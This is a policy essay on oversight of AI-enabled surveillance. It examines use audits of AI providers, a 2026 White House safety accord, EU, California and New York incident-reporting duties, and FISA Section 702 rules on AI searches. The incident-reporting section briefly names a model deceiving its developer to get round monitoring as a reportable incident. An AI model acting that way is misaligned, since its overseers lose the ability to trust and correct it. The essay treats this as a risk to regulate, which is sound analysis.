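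The company usually makes further redactions to an audit report before publication, within whatever limits the law or contract sets. An auditor paid by the company may not notice that several small redactions together hide the main finding. The published report of a use audit can safely include how many records the auditor examined, how the auditor chose them, how many were violations and which groups of customers were outside the scope.

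The company also tends to decide whether to correct what an audit finds. The auditor may have left before the company changes anything, and may never learn whether the change worked. A second sample a few months later would show whether it did. In surveillance cases, besides fixing the software, someone has to decide whether to tell the people whom the customer looked up. The company may prefer not to, and an auditor hired to check controls has no reason to raise the question.

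Changing who hires the auditor would ease the pressure at every step. A regulator could keep a list of qualified auditors, assign one to each provider and collect the fee from the provider. But a government that chose the auditor might gain access to the records of newsrooms that investigate it, so it would be safer for a body independent of ministers to choose.

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act already provides a milder remedy. It makes the largest online platforms pay for a yearly independent audit, forbids fees that depend on the result, excludes auditors who have recently done other work for the platform on the same matters, and limits an auditor to ten years in a row.

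### The White House accord of 29 September

President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. The first layer is internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems. An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls. An independent board committee receives reports from the other three layers and oversees the fixes.

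Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Its text mentions possible future laws or regulations but creates none. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called it "a start", while David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Deutscher points out that the companies that signed already had several of the measures in place.

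On 3 December, the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on the accord's first deadlines. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that companies face no penalty for missing the dates.

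Oddly, companies must hire auditors a month before they need to have standards for the auditors to apply, and those standards are internal. Desai also objects that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore both keep the promise with audits of very different quality.

Mascellino lists the risks as cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into systems or use them in unintended ways, but does not list surveillance by customers. The accord introduces these risks as examples, so the list may not be complete, and a company could choose to add surveillance. But the external auditor assesses the company's controls, which makes this a safeguards audit, and a company could meet every commitment without anyone opening a customer's log.

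The task force is unlikely to press for more. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and its members include Vice President JD Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). Clayton's office oversees the CIA, the NSA and the other American intelligence agencies, which are among the biggest potential users of automated intelligence. He may well understand the risks better than most officials, but an audit of surveillance uses would examine some of the agencies his office oversees.

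### Legal duties in Europe and the American states

The accord is voluntary, and the laws so far require less than the debate about them might suggest. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks, but it doesn't require a yearly outside audit. The legal memo *AI Audits* explains that a voluntary code of practice adds independent external model evaluations and security reviews. Mass surveillance isn't among the four risks the code names, though developers must also consider threats to fundamental rights. The Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

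California's frontier AI law, SB 53, makes large developers publish their safety practices and lets the state check some of their claims. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes this approach as a way to gather evidence for later rules, and says California still needs to strengthen its system for assessing models. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two more bills. CIO Dive reported that SB 813 sets out how outside organisations can assess AI models against state law, and that AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors with standards for independence. Neither bill requires developers to hire an auditor. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology called them a first step towards a system where more audits are required or expected.

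New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, leaves outside assessment almost entirely to the developer, according to *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law*, a bill introduced in July 2026, would add third-party verification.

Only Illinois has gone further. From 2028, large developers there must hire an independent auditor each year to check whether they comply with the law's rules on safety frameworks, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The auditor must have access to all necessary materials. But the developer may redact trade secrets and security matters before sending the report to the state, and no state body has an explicit right to see the full version. The developer must keep the full version for as long as it deploys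 a frontier model and for five years afterward. Anthropic and OpenAI supported the law, which leaves open who will perform the audits, as CPA Practice Advisor's *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* points out.

| Place | Must a frontier developer hire an outside auditor? | What outsiders examine |
|---|---|---|
| EU | No yearly duty under the AI Act; the voluntary code has outside evaluations | Models and the developer's security |
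| California | No; the state is setting rules for auditors whom companies choose to hire | Compliance with state law |
| New York | No; a bill would add verification | Whatever the developer chooses |
| Illinois | Yes, yearly from 2028 | Compliance with the safety framework rules |

None of these laws requires a use audit. The state laws focus on catastrophic risks, which SB 53 defines as events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Tracking a thousand dissidents would probably not meet that definition. A legislature that wanted use audits could build on the Illinois law by adding a rule about searches for private people and giving a state body the right to read the full report.

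### Reading customers' logs

Audits of use face a serious privacy objection. Customers tell AI models about their illnesses, marriages, legal troubles and plans, and most of these customers have done nothing wrong. An auditor looking for surveillance would read some of their conversations, and might learn which official a newsroom was investigating. The audit could also be a second intrusion for someone a stalker had looked up, because the auditor would read the profile the stalker had compiled. Copying logs for an auditor also creates another target for thieves. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, though it believes nobody reached sensitive information in either.

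Removing names from an audit file doesn't fully protect the people in it, because someone could use methods like those of Lermen and colleagues to identify them from the remaining details. It would also hide the evidence, because the auditor could no longer see that 40 requests concerned the same person. The provider can preserve that pattern by replacing each name with a consistent code, but the other details could still identify someone.

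Audits are safer when software does most of the reading on the provider's own computers. The auditor writes the search, receives counts of matching records, and opens an individual record only if it meets a rule agreed beforehand. Each opening could also require approval from a second person, perhaps from a panel that includes reporters and lawyers. The system would log what the auditor read so that someone could check the auditor's work. Software will miss some abuses and wrongly flag some users, such as novelists researching a plot, but people would read far fewer innocent conversations.

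Providers can also study use in bulk. In 2024 Anthropic described Clio, a system that groups similar conversations and shows staff a summary of each group, leaving out groups with too few users. This protects privacy well and can reveal common misuse, but it may hide a lone stalker because the system omits groups that small.

The legal justification for searching customers' records depends on who orders the search. If the provider orders it, the provider can state in its contract that an independent auditor may examine customers' records, and the auditor can accept a duty of confidentiality. If a law requires the search, European data protection law allows it as long as that law is proportionate and the auditor sees no more personal data than necessary. A contract is a weaker justification for examining data about the people whom customers look up, because those people never agreed to it.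 The best argument for examining their data is that the audit exists largely to protect them.

A search that the government orders needs stronger limits, because without them a law against surveillance would give the government a new way to conduct it. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the US Supreme Court struck down a rule that let police inspect hotels' guest registers on demand, because hotel owners had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand first. Query logs reveal much more than guest registers. An audit law would be easier to defend if providers could challenge a demand before complying, and if auditors could not pass what they read to the police except in narrow cases, such as an immediate threat to life.

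## Duties to report incidents

Reporting duties require a company that discovers certain harms or failures to tell an authority within days. The authority can then compare reports from different companies before the public hears of any of the incidents. An auditor, by contrast, may arrive a year after the misuse and sees only one company's records.

Suppose a consultancy wants profiles of 500 journalists and splits the names evenly among five AI providers. Each provider sees a customer researching 100 people, as a conference organiser might. Two providers become suspicious and close the consultancy's accounts, but it continues with the other three. If both providers reported this to a regulator, the regulator might notice that the accounts shared a payment card or address, and could warn the other three providers before the work was finished.

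The European Commission lists early detection of risks among the aims of its reporting rules, along with accountability, quick action and public trust. Early detection matters a great deal in surveillance because the targets seldom know they have anything to complain about.

### The duties in Europe, California and New York

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents". The definition, which DLA Piper (2025) quotes, covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and serious harm to property or the environment. It also covers breaches of "obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights", and neither American state has a similar provision.

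The Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The voluntary code of practice sets the deadlines. Companies that sign it must send a first report within 2 to 15 days, updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). The first report is due within two days for disrupted infrastructure and 15 days for a breach of fundamental rights. Signatories must also look for incidents in press reports and research papers, and give outsiders a way to report them.

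Under a separate duty, set out in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, providers of "high-risk" systems must report incidents to national authorities. This duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amendment called the AI Omnibus came into force and postponed most rules for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. According to the National Law Review, the postponement includes AI used in law enforcement. Article 73 is outside the postponed chapter, but it covers only systems classed as high-risk under that chapter, so it will probably have little effect before December 2027.

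California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (its learned parameters), and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
- Outside a test designed to provoke it, a model deceives its developer to get round monitoring, and this materially raises catastrophic risk.

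Only the deception clause can apply before anyone is hurt. Every frontier developer must report incidents, but only those with yearly revenue above $500 million can be penalized for failing to. The maximum penalty is $1 million, about 0.2% of revenue for the smallest of these companies.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The final version, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026, is closer to California's law but keeps a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The 72 hours begin when a developer concludes that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. A company therefore cannot gain much time by prolonging its internal inquiry.

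| | EU, general-purpose models | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Serious harm to health, infrastructure, property or the environment; breach of rules protecting fundamental rights | The four kinds of incident listed above | The same four kinds |
| Who reports | Providers of models with "systemic risk" | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | The same |
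| To whom | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| First report | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | 15 days; 24 hours if the incident puts life in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if the incident puts life in imminent danger |
| Confidentiality | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information | Exempt from public records requests | Exempt from public records requests |
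| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The Commission has had power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since August 2026. California will publish an anonymised summary of incidents each year from 2027, and New York will do the same from 2028. CalMatters (2025) found that even legislators in California may receive reports with trade secrets removed.

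### Whether federal law will override the states

No federal statute overrides these state laws. Up to late November 2026, the attempts to override them were an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed Federal Trade Commission statement, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July, would require developers to report incidents to a new under secretary in the Commerce Department. It would also bar states from placing new duties on developers in three areas, including incident reporting. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the sponsor's summary names SB 53 and the RAISE Act among the laws the bill would displace. The post also warns that the ban on state rules does not depend on the federal duties, so if a court struck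 down those duties, developers might not have to report to anyone.

Representative Trahan proposed in November that more protective state laws should survive. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a Senate draft would also override state AI laws. Under Trahan's version, a state could probably add surveillance to the list of reportable incidents. The July version would still let a state regulate the people who use AI, but few customers would report their own spying even if a rule required it.

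### Five hundred journalists, one provider

Now suppose the consultancy gives all 500 names to a single provider. The consultancy uploads the journalists' articles, social media posts and some purchased phone-location records to a hosted model, and asks where each journalist lives, whom they meet and who their sources might be. The provider's staff discover this after six weeks. As far as they know, nobody has been hurt, and the model did exactly what the customer asked.

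In California, the provider would have nothing to report. Nobody stole the weights or lost control of the model, and the model deceived no one. The state's definition of catastrophic risk covers only three kinds of event: expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, a cyberattack or serious crime that a model commits without meaningful human supervision, and a model evading control. In this case, a person was in charge throughout. Even if someone used the profiles to murder 60 of the journalists, the case might fall outside the definition.

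The 24-hour rule would not help, because it applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents. SB 53 also excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible elsewhere in a substantially similar form. The provider could invoke this exclusion, though scattered posts are hardly similar to a finished profile.

The result would be the same under New York's law from January. An earlier version listed "unauthorized use of a frontier model" (National Law Review), but the final version dropped it. Even the earlier version might not have covered this case, because an event short of actual critical harm had to provide "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm" (Willkie, 2025), and critical harm meant mass casualties or enormous damage. The FRONTIER Act's definition also focuses on stolen weights, catastrophic harm, loss of control and deception (Office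 of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026).

If the journalists are in the EU, the case is probably reportable there. Secretly compiling files on people's movements and contacts would usually break data protection law, which protects a fundamental right. The Act's explanatory text refers to incidents caused by the "development or use" of a model (*Recital 115*, ai-act-law.eu), so misuse by a customer can count.

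The provider could argue that it need not report, because the definition refers to an "incident or malfunctioning" of an AI system and this system worked perfectly. It could also argue that the customer, not the model, broke the law. Its position is weak, since the definition includes harm that a system indirectly leads to, but the Commission's 2025 draft guidance does not settle the matter. That guidance covers only high-risk systems, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) explains. If the consultancy and all 500 journalists were in the United States, there would probably be no breach of EU law to report.

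Ordinary data-breach laws would not cover the case either, because they deal with failures of security and the consultancy didn't break into anything. American legislators wrote the AI laws mainly to address weapons and models that disobey, but surveillance depends on a model that follows instructions. Surveillance also harms people separately, so the harms seldom add up to the single incident with 50 casualties that SB 53 requires.

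### What companies disclose voluntarily

Most public evidence of this kind of misuse comes from reports that OpenAI and Anthropic publish about accounts they have banned. In February 2025, OpenAI described people, probably in China, who had used ChatGPT to debug and promote a tool for monitoring social media posts about protests in Western countries. They claimed the tool sent its findings to the Chinese authorities. The tool seemed to run at least partly on an open-weight model from Meta, so closing the ChatGPT accounts would not have shut it down.

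OpenAI's October 2025 report described a user who wanted help planning a system that would compare Uyghurs' travel bookings with police records. Another user wanted promotional material for a tool that would search social media for political and religious content, supposedly for a government client. OpenAI banned the accounts but did not establish whether anyone had built either system.

In February 2026, OpenAI reported on a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had asked ChatGPT to edit reports about a campaign against dissidents abroad. The campaign apparently involved hundreds of operators and thousands of fake accounts. In one episode, operators posed as American immigration officials to intimidate a dissident. OpenAI learned of the campaign through the user's editing requests, which was lucky and is not a reliable way to detect such campaigns.

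Anthropic's cases are closer to crime and hacking. In April 2025 it described someone trying to collect leaked passwords for security cameras, but could not confirm that the attempt had worked. In August it reported that a Russian-speaking criminal had used its Claude model to turn data stolen from infected computers into profiles of their owners. In November it disclosed that hackers it believed worked for the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations and had broken into a few. Anthropic had detected the campaign in mid-September, two months before it told the public.

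These reports explain methods well. They usually leave out how many people a user looked up, how long the account had been active, and whether anyone told the targets. They also don't count the suspicious accounts that staff reviewed and cleared. The OpenAI surveillance cases cited here all point to China. Most of the abuse may come from there, or OpenAI's investigators may look there most carefully. An approved government customer that monitors people within the terms of its contract would not appear in a list of banned accounts.

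### A definition that covers surveillance

A duty that caught the 500-journalist case might read:

> A provider must report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that a customer has used its AI system to uncover private facts about people, such as their homes, movements, relationships or anonymous accounts, outside a registered investigation or a specific legal power, if the use
>
> (a) covers 50 or more private individuals within 90 days;
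>
> (b) selects people because they are journalists, lawyers or campaigners, or because of their politics, religion or ethnicity; or
>
> (c) appears likely to lead to violence, stalking or blackmail.

The duty would apply to any company that hosts a model or sells a search service built on one, whatever the model's size. Clause (b) has no minimum number, so splitting the journalists among five providers would not avoid it. The duty cannot cover someone who runs a downloaded model privately.

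The provider would send a first notice within 72 hours of having reasonable grounds, or within 24 hours if someone seemed to be in immediate danger. The notice would give the customer's identity, the method, the approximate number and kind of people affected, and whether the account was still open. A full report would follow within 30 days, describing the chain of events, the safeguards that failed and the steps taken to warn the targets. The EU code counts its final deadline from the incident's resolution, which suits incidents with a clear end, such as a power cut, better than the release of profiles that can't be retrieved.

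The regulator also needs a deadline. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that it is unclear what happens after a report is made under California's law. Under this proposal, the regulator would have five working days to decide whether to warn other providers.

Near misses need a lighter rule. A near miss is an attempt that met one of the three conditions but failed, or a weakness that would have allowed such an attempt. The provider would report a near miss individually within 30 days if the same method might work against other companies, and would count all others in a quarterly total. Ten thousand blunt requests that the model refused would appear only in that total. If a customer reworded a refused request and got the profiles, that would be a full incident.

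NASA has collected confidential reports of aviation near misses since 1976, removing identifying details before sharing the lessons. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for accidental violations that a pilot reports within ten days. An AI provider could similarly avoid a penalty for a weakness it reported and fixed, but not for one it concealed.

### Too many reports, too few, or a leak

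The definition doesn't cover the lists of journalists that public relations agencies make every day, as long as they record work addresses and subjects rather than homes and sources. It also wouldn't cover a recruiter who checks the job histories of 200 applicants, or Bellingcat's identification of a handful of agents behind the Navalny poisoning, even if the group had not registered the case. Some honest users would still trigger reports, such as a human rights group tracing 60 militia members, and the notice should let them explain.

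The trigger for reporting has a large effect on the regulator's workload. If a provider's software flagged 10,000 accounts a year and staff found reasonable grounds in 200, reading a report on every flag at two hours each would take 20,000 hours, or more than ten years of one person's work. Reading only the 200 reviewed cases would take 400 hours. American financial firms, for which the cautious choice is to file, submitted about 4.6 million reports of suspicious activity in the 2023 fiscal year.

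Under-reporting is harder to fix, because a provider that must report only the incidents it knows about has a reason not to look for them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) makes a related criticism of California's law, that enforcement depends on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The draft duty should require staff to review serious automated warnings within 14 days, and a senior executive to sign a statement even when there is nothing to report. Auditors could then check the statement against the logs.

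Publishing each company's incident total would be risky because newspapers would probably criticise a provider that reported 200 incidents, when the regulator should be questioning a similar provider that reported only three. Totals would be fairer if published with the number of accounts each company reviewed.

An incident report, like an audit file, could repeat the original harm, since the consultancy's full file would contain 500 home addresses and guesses about confidential sources. Reports should therefore leave out the profiles and the targets' names. An independent body could hold coded versions of the names and check whether several providers had reported the same people. The body would need to keep a secret key for the coding, because without one, anyone with a list of journalists could code those names the same way and compare the results.

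Journalists who have been profiled still need to be told. Apple already warns people when it believes they have been targeted with mercenary spyware, and has done so in more than 150 countries. An AI provider could send similar warnings within the 30 days, unless a court ordered a delay. The warnings would sometimes alarm people over a false match, and the provider may not have the contact details it needs, but a journalist who knows about a profile can at least protect a source.

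### When the customer is a government

Suppose the consultancy replies that its client is an American intelligence agency and the project is classified. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both exclude lawful federal activity from their definitions of catastrophic risk. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. The EU's AI Act exempts systems used only for national security. The draft definition has its own exception for a specific legal power, but a provider can't check that power if it isn't allowed to read about it.

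A blanket exemption for government agencies would leave out the customers with the most data. Full disclosure to an ordinary regulator, however, could expose a legitimate operation, such as a search for a foreign spy posing as a reporter. A workable rule would still require the provider to send a first notice within 72 hours, saying only that a customer claimed government authority for a search that met the definition. The full report would go to the agency's inspector general and the congressional intelligence committees, whose cleared staff could ask the agency for its legal basis.

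A statute that requires companies to report incidents would have to name the offices that receive the reports. Otherwise an employee who reported in good faith might commit a crime by sending classified material to the wrong office. The statute should also override any contract term that forbids the report. A company that depends on government work may be reluctant to complain about its customer, and a legal duty lets it say it had no choice.

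On a classified network, the provider may have no access to the logs. The agency would then have to report on itself, as it already does when it sends compliance reports to an intelligence court. The public could get a yearly count of incidents across all providers, published late enough and in broad enough ranges to hide individual operations. Legislators could ask about a sudden rise, though a count of zero would be hard to interpret.

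Incidents involving foreign governments should not be exempt from reporting. If a foreign ministry asks an American provider for profiles of exiled reporters, the ministry's secrecy rules do not excuse the provider from reporting it. The notice should leave out the reporters' names, partly because they might not want their details in American government files.

Private customers might also invoke secrecy falsely. A consultancy working for an oligarch could claim to work for the CIA and hope that nervous staff would stop asking questions. The inspector general's office would need a contact who could confirm or deny such a claim within the 72 hours. The provider should suspend the searches until it has an answer.

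## Legal oversight of intelligence agencies that use AI

Inspectors general and intelligence committees can read secret reports that an ordinary regulator cannot. They also need rules to judge an agency against. In the United States, the strictest rules on searching stored messages depend on the search terms an analyst types, but an AI system can give the analyst much the same information in answer to a question that doesn't name anyone.

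### How oversight works without AI

Democracies divide oversight of their intelligence services. Ministers set priorities, judges approve intrusive methods, legislators hold inquiries, and lawyers and inspectors inside the services check daily work. According to DCAF's *Intelligence Oversight in the Age of Digitalization*, a briefing from a Geneva foundation that advises governments on security services, overseers need independence, discretion, the power to compel testimony, and access to staff, sites and classified files. The briefing adds that overseers get less help than the services do in keeping up with technology.

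The best documented example is Section 702, part of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). Congress passed FISA in 1978 after learning that the government had spied on civil rights activists, anti-war protesters and political opponents. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute that campaigns for limits on surveillance, recounted this history in testimony in January (Goitein, 2026). FISA normally requires a court order for each person under surveillance in the United States. Section 702, added in 2008, drops that requirement for foreigners abroad whose messages pass through American companies.

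The attorney general and the director of national intelligence certify a surveillance programme for up to a year. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, or FISA court, which works mostly in secret, approves the procedures for choosing targets and for handling and searching the messages collected. It does not approve the individual targets, who numbered almost 350,000 in 2025.

Agencies may not target Americans under Section 702, but they collect Americans' messages to and from the targets. Rules called minimisation procedures limit how agencies keep and share these messages. Agencies must delete most unreviewed material after five years, and their reports replace an American's name with a label such as "USP1". An official who wants the name has to request it, and the agency logs the request.

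The U.S. Code's *Procedures for targeting certain persons outside the United States*, the text of Section 702, also requires agencies to record every search term that identifies an American. Before running such a search, FBI staff must write down a factual reason and, unless someone's life or safety is at risk, get approval from a supervisor or lawyer. They normally need the deputy director's approval to search for a politician or a news organisation.

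The attorney general and the director of national intelligence assess compliance every six months and report to the court and to Congress. If the court finds a procedure defective, the government must fix it within 30 days or stop using it. Congress also required the Justice Department to audit every FBI search for an American, but set that duty to expire after two years, in April 2026.

This oversight has exposed serious abuses. The FBI's violations, which the FISA court called "persistent and widespread", included searches for people arrested at protests and for political donors. Auditors could find these searches because someone had typed a name into a system that kept a record.

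Agencies also collect messages overseas under Executive Order 12333, a presidential order that permits bulk collection with no court involved. Under one programme, the NSA recorded nearly every mobile phone call in the Bahamas and kept the recordings for 30 days. The executive branch writes and supervises all the rules for this material, which resemble those for Section 702 but are weaker.

### A search that names nobody

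Faiza Patel, in Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*, argues that language models undermine the rules on searching. Older tools found messages containing a particular name or address. A model matches meaning, so an analyst can ask who is organising a protest and find someone whose messages never use the word. The model can also write and refine its own search terms. In *Congress is on the verge of enabling AI mass surveillance* (Ball, 2026), Goitein similarly argues that if a model analyses the whole database, the government could claim that it never searched for any particular American.

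Suppose an analyst asks a model who is planning to blockade a port that handles arms shipments. The model compares the question with ten million stored messages and names 40 people, 12 of them American. The analyst has learned about 12 Americans, but the question named no one, so it does not appear in the record of search terms that identify Americans.

The statute defines a query as using "one or more terms" to retrieve communications of or concerning Americans, and the terms need not be names. A typed question consists of terms, so a question meant to retrieve such communications is probably a query. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, a note in the *Texas Law Review*, explains that an analyst making any query generally needs a foreign intelligence purpose, terms that are not overly broad, and a recorded factual justification.

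Two redacted FISA court rulings distinguish automated processing from queries. In 2023 the NSA asked to exclude "processing" from its definition of a query, and the court agreed. Processing covers automated steps that label or organise messages, but not showing them to a person or using them for intelligence analysis without a person. In 2024 the court approved a CIA tool that processes messages as they arrive but returns them only when an analyst makes a query. The court was concerned that software could harm people without anyone reading the messages, for example by putting an American on a no-fly list by itself.

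Restore the Fourth, a group that campaigns against mass surveillance, overstates what these rulings allow when it imagines an agent typing a prompt that nobody needs to log or justify. One of its examples, a request for every message with a better than 50% chance of containing evidence of terrorism, might well break the rule against overly broad terms.

Patel and Goitein's argument holds in a narrower form. The duty to record searches for Americans and most of the FBI's approval rules apply only when a search term identifies an American. The port question contains no such term, so it counts as a query but not as one about Americans. An FBI lawyer might still have to approve it, because the statute requires approval for "batch job technology (or successor tool)", and an AI agent that runs hundreds of searches could be a successor tool. The statute has no such rule for the NSA or the CIA.

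The court's distinction between processing and searching creates another problem. Suppose software labels every sender in the database with a probability of organising protests. The intrusion is minimal on the court's reasoning because nobody has looked at the labels, but an analyst can then find the most likely organisers with a single search. The *Texas Law Review* note defends the court's approach on the ground that information inside a machine is inert until somebody can observe it. That defence is reasonable for an index of words but less convincing for a stored judgement about a person, because the system has already assessed everyone by the time the analyst has to justify a search. The public versions of the rulings do not show whether any agency has such labels.

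The government's public explanations do not settle the matter. The NSA's *U.S. Person Query Terms Explained* gives an email address and a phone number as examples of terms that identify an American, and compares a query to finding a message in an inbox. That comparison fits older software better than a model that summarises the inbox. Any FISA court ruling on current language models is classified.

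Courts disagree about whether searches for Americans need a warrant, even when an analyst types the name. The government argues, according to Lawfare, that a query collects nothing new and only helps analysts find what the agency already lawfully holds. The FISA court accepted in 2024 that such searches are constitutional without a warrant. A federal appeals court had held in 2019 that each search needs its own constitutional justification, and in 2025 a trial judge in the same case ruled that a search for an American had required a warrant. Lawfare reports that the judge feared the government could otherwise keep a huge database and search it whenever it wanted. But a warrant rule that applied only to searches for named Americans would not cover the port question.

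### Masked names and old messages

Masking and deletion have similar weaknesses. A model that reads several reports about "USP1" may work out who the person is from the details, much as the systems tested by Lermen and colleagues identified anonymous account holders. The analyst would then learn the name without filing a request, and no log would show it.

The five-year deletion rule relies on nobody having time to review most of the messages. A senior official can keep a message longer by certifying that it serves a foreign intelligence need, and a model could draft millions of these justifications. Reviewing a million drafts at one minute each would take an official about nine years of full-time work. In practice the official would approve them in bulk, and the deadline would apply to very few messages.

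Unreliable answers make these problems worse. American analysts have to document their sources and separate what they know from what they infer. Patel doubts that a language model can meet those standards, because it may invent facts or answer the same question differently the next day. This is too pessimistic for systems that retrieve documents and link to them, since a reader can check each one. The doubt is better founded for predictions. If a model flags someone as a likely attacker and no attack follows, nobody can tell whether the model was wrong or something prevented the attack.

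### The lapse in June and the fight over renewal

Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, after Congress briefly extended it in April. The last attempts to renew it failed during a dispute over President Trump's choice of Bill Pulte as acting director of national intelligence, according to The Record. Many members of Congress also wanted stronger protection for Americans.

Surveillance continued after the lapse. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* explains that existing orders stay valid until they expire and that the FISA court continues to oversee them. The court had approved new year-long certifications on 17 March 2026, so the programme can run until March 2027. The Brennan Center cites a 2008 precedent in which Yahoo refused to comply with orders during a gap between two surveillance laws, and the court ruled that the orders still applied. Malay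 Mail (2026) reported before the lapse that phone companies might still hesitate to hand over data without a clear renewal.

In November the director of national intelligence, the attorney general and the CIA's director asked Congress to restore Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Supporters of renewal, including two senior Democrats, Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner, want to act before the new Congress sits in January, reports Sledge (2026) in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*. Baratta (2026) reports in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* that the plan was to use the annual defence bill, and that the new Democratic majority would probably reform the programme. On 9 December, Ball reported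 that leaders might combine renewal with defence, farming and government funding in one large bill, which opponents would struggle to stop.

Even a short renewal could allow surveillance to continue long after the law expired. If Congress restored the law for six months in December 2026, the court could approve new certifications just before it expired in June 2027, and surveillance could continue until June 2028. A one-year renewal could allow the programme to run until December 2028, a month before the end of Trump's term. Congress could change the rules at any time, but Ball writes that its leaders seldom allow votes on surveillance reform unless a power is about to expire. The December vote may therefore decide whether Congress considers the use of AI in this programme before 2028.

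### What the reform bills would change

The most relevant bill is the U.S. Senate's *Security And Freedom Enhancement Act of 2026* (SAFE Act), which two Republicans and two Democrats introduced in February. It defines a query as the use of "any technique, whether manual or automated" to detect or retrieve Section 702 information. This definition would probably cover both labelling every sender and the search that follows.

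The bill's stricter rules would apply if a search used a term associated with an American or someone in the United States, if it was partly meant to find information about such people, or if there was specific reason to believe it would find such information. Officials would then need a warrant or a similar order to read the contents, except in emergencies, with consent, or for some defensive cybersecurity work. The Justice Department would audit the FBI's searches for Americans in every 180-day period and send Congress the unredacted results.

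The bill would cover the port question if the analyst was looking partly for people in the United States. If the analyst sought only foreign organisers and the model also returned 12 Americans, coverage would depend on whether there had been "specific reason" to expect them. An agency might say it had a general expectation but no specific reason. The warrant rule also limits what an "officer or employee" may read, so it might not stop software that reads a message and adds the sender to a watchlist without showing the message to anyone.

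The Government Surveillance Reform Act would also require warrants for searches about Americans, except in emergencies. Patel supports the bill but says Congress must also address language models. An amendment that the House Rules Committee (2026) published in April would also have rewritten the definition of a query. A writer in Lawfare suggests giving the FISA court a role in searches about Americans without requiring a full warrant. That might suit AI better than either a full warrant requirement or no court role, because a judge can review a type of automated analysis before an agency uses it, while a warrant usually concerns one suspect.

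### Missing overseers, and the NSA's two roles

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, used to produce the most detailed public reports on Section 702. In January 2025 Trump removed its Democratic members, which left it with too few members to issue reports as a board. It still could not do so in August 2026, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation. No other body publishes comparable reviews based on classified evidence.

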